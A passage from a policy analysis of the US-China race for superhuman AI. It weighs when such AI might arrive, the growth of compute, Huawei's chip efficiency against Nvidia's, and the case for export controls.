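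Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose instead that the United States prepare to survive a rival's progress by strengthening its AI industry against attack and developing defences against AI-enabled weapons. If this worked, losing the race would matter less and both sides would have less reason to strike first. Another RAND paper suggests that if AI causes serious accidents, the country that copes with them best could overtake the one that got there first.

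### Early or late

Much of the dispute depends on when superhuman AI arrives, because today's chips matter only if it arrives soon. The world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continues, the chips that exist at the end of 2026 will make up 9 per cent of the stock two years later and 0.3 per cent after five years. Even if the stock only doubled each year, they would make up 3 per cent of it after five years, and many would have worn out. By then, the contest would depend on which country could make and power more new chips.

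| Superhuman AI arrives | What would mostly decide who leads | Likely leader | Could a lead be decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By about 2028 | Chips installed or on order | United States | Yes, if AI speeds up its own development |
| Around 2030 | Chip and memory factories | United States, perhaps by less | Yes, on the same condition |
| Mid-2030s, in a sudden jump | Chip factories, power and calculation per watt | Uncertain | Yes |
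| Mid-2030s or later, gradually | How widely each economy uses AI | Uncertain | Probably not |

The brute-force argument holds only if China leads in compute and that lead is decisive. If superhuman AI comes early, the lead could be decisive but would be American. If AI develops gradually, China could take the lead, but other countries would probably have time to respond. Only the third case, in which AI begins to improve itself rapidly in the 2030s, clearly allows both conditions. The AI Futures Project accepts that China would be in a strong position in that case.

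Around 2030, China would probably still be far behind the United States in compute. Even in Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei would make less than a fifth as much compute in 2030 as Nvidia is on course to make in 2028. The mid-2030s are harder to judge. By then China might have its own EUV machines and enough memory, and power could become the limit for both countries.

Even then, China's surplus power would help only if its chips were efficient enough. Suppose both countries had all the chips they could run and gave AI the same share of their electricity. China generates 2.4 times as much electricity as America, so it would have more compute only if its chips used less than 2.4 times as much energy per operation. Huawei's 2025 machines use 2.3 times as much as Nvidia's for 16-bit numbers, which would have put China slightly ahead. Its 2026 machines would put China behind, because they use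 about five times as much for 16-bit numbers and 12 times as much for 8-bit ones. China could give AI a larger share of its power or build more power stations, but to make up for the 8-bit gap it would need 12 times as much power for AI as America. Waiting ten years would therefore help China only if it also narrowed the efficiency gap, which has been widening.

Forecasts made in 2026 differ by a decade or more. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, which belongs in the first row of the table. Ding thinks AI might not have much effect on national power for ten years or longer. He points out that in January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected such AI in 2026 or 2027, so the forecast had slipped by a year or two in 16 months. That is a good reason to doubt any exact date. But Ding was writing before OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026.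 That result makes an early date more believable, at least in fields where a computer can check the answers.

These dates also affect whether America should restrict chip sales to China. If superhuman AI is two years away, export controls protect America's lead when it matters most. If it is ten years away, Ding argues, the controls may do more harm, because they push China to build a chip industry that Washington cannot restrict. The AI Futures Project thinks strict enforcement, including controls on chipmaking equipment, could delay China's independence in chips until the late 2030s, compared with the early 2030s under loose enforcement. Alexander doubts that selling chips would slow China's industry, since Beijing wants to be self-sufficient and can buy foreign chips while it develops its own.
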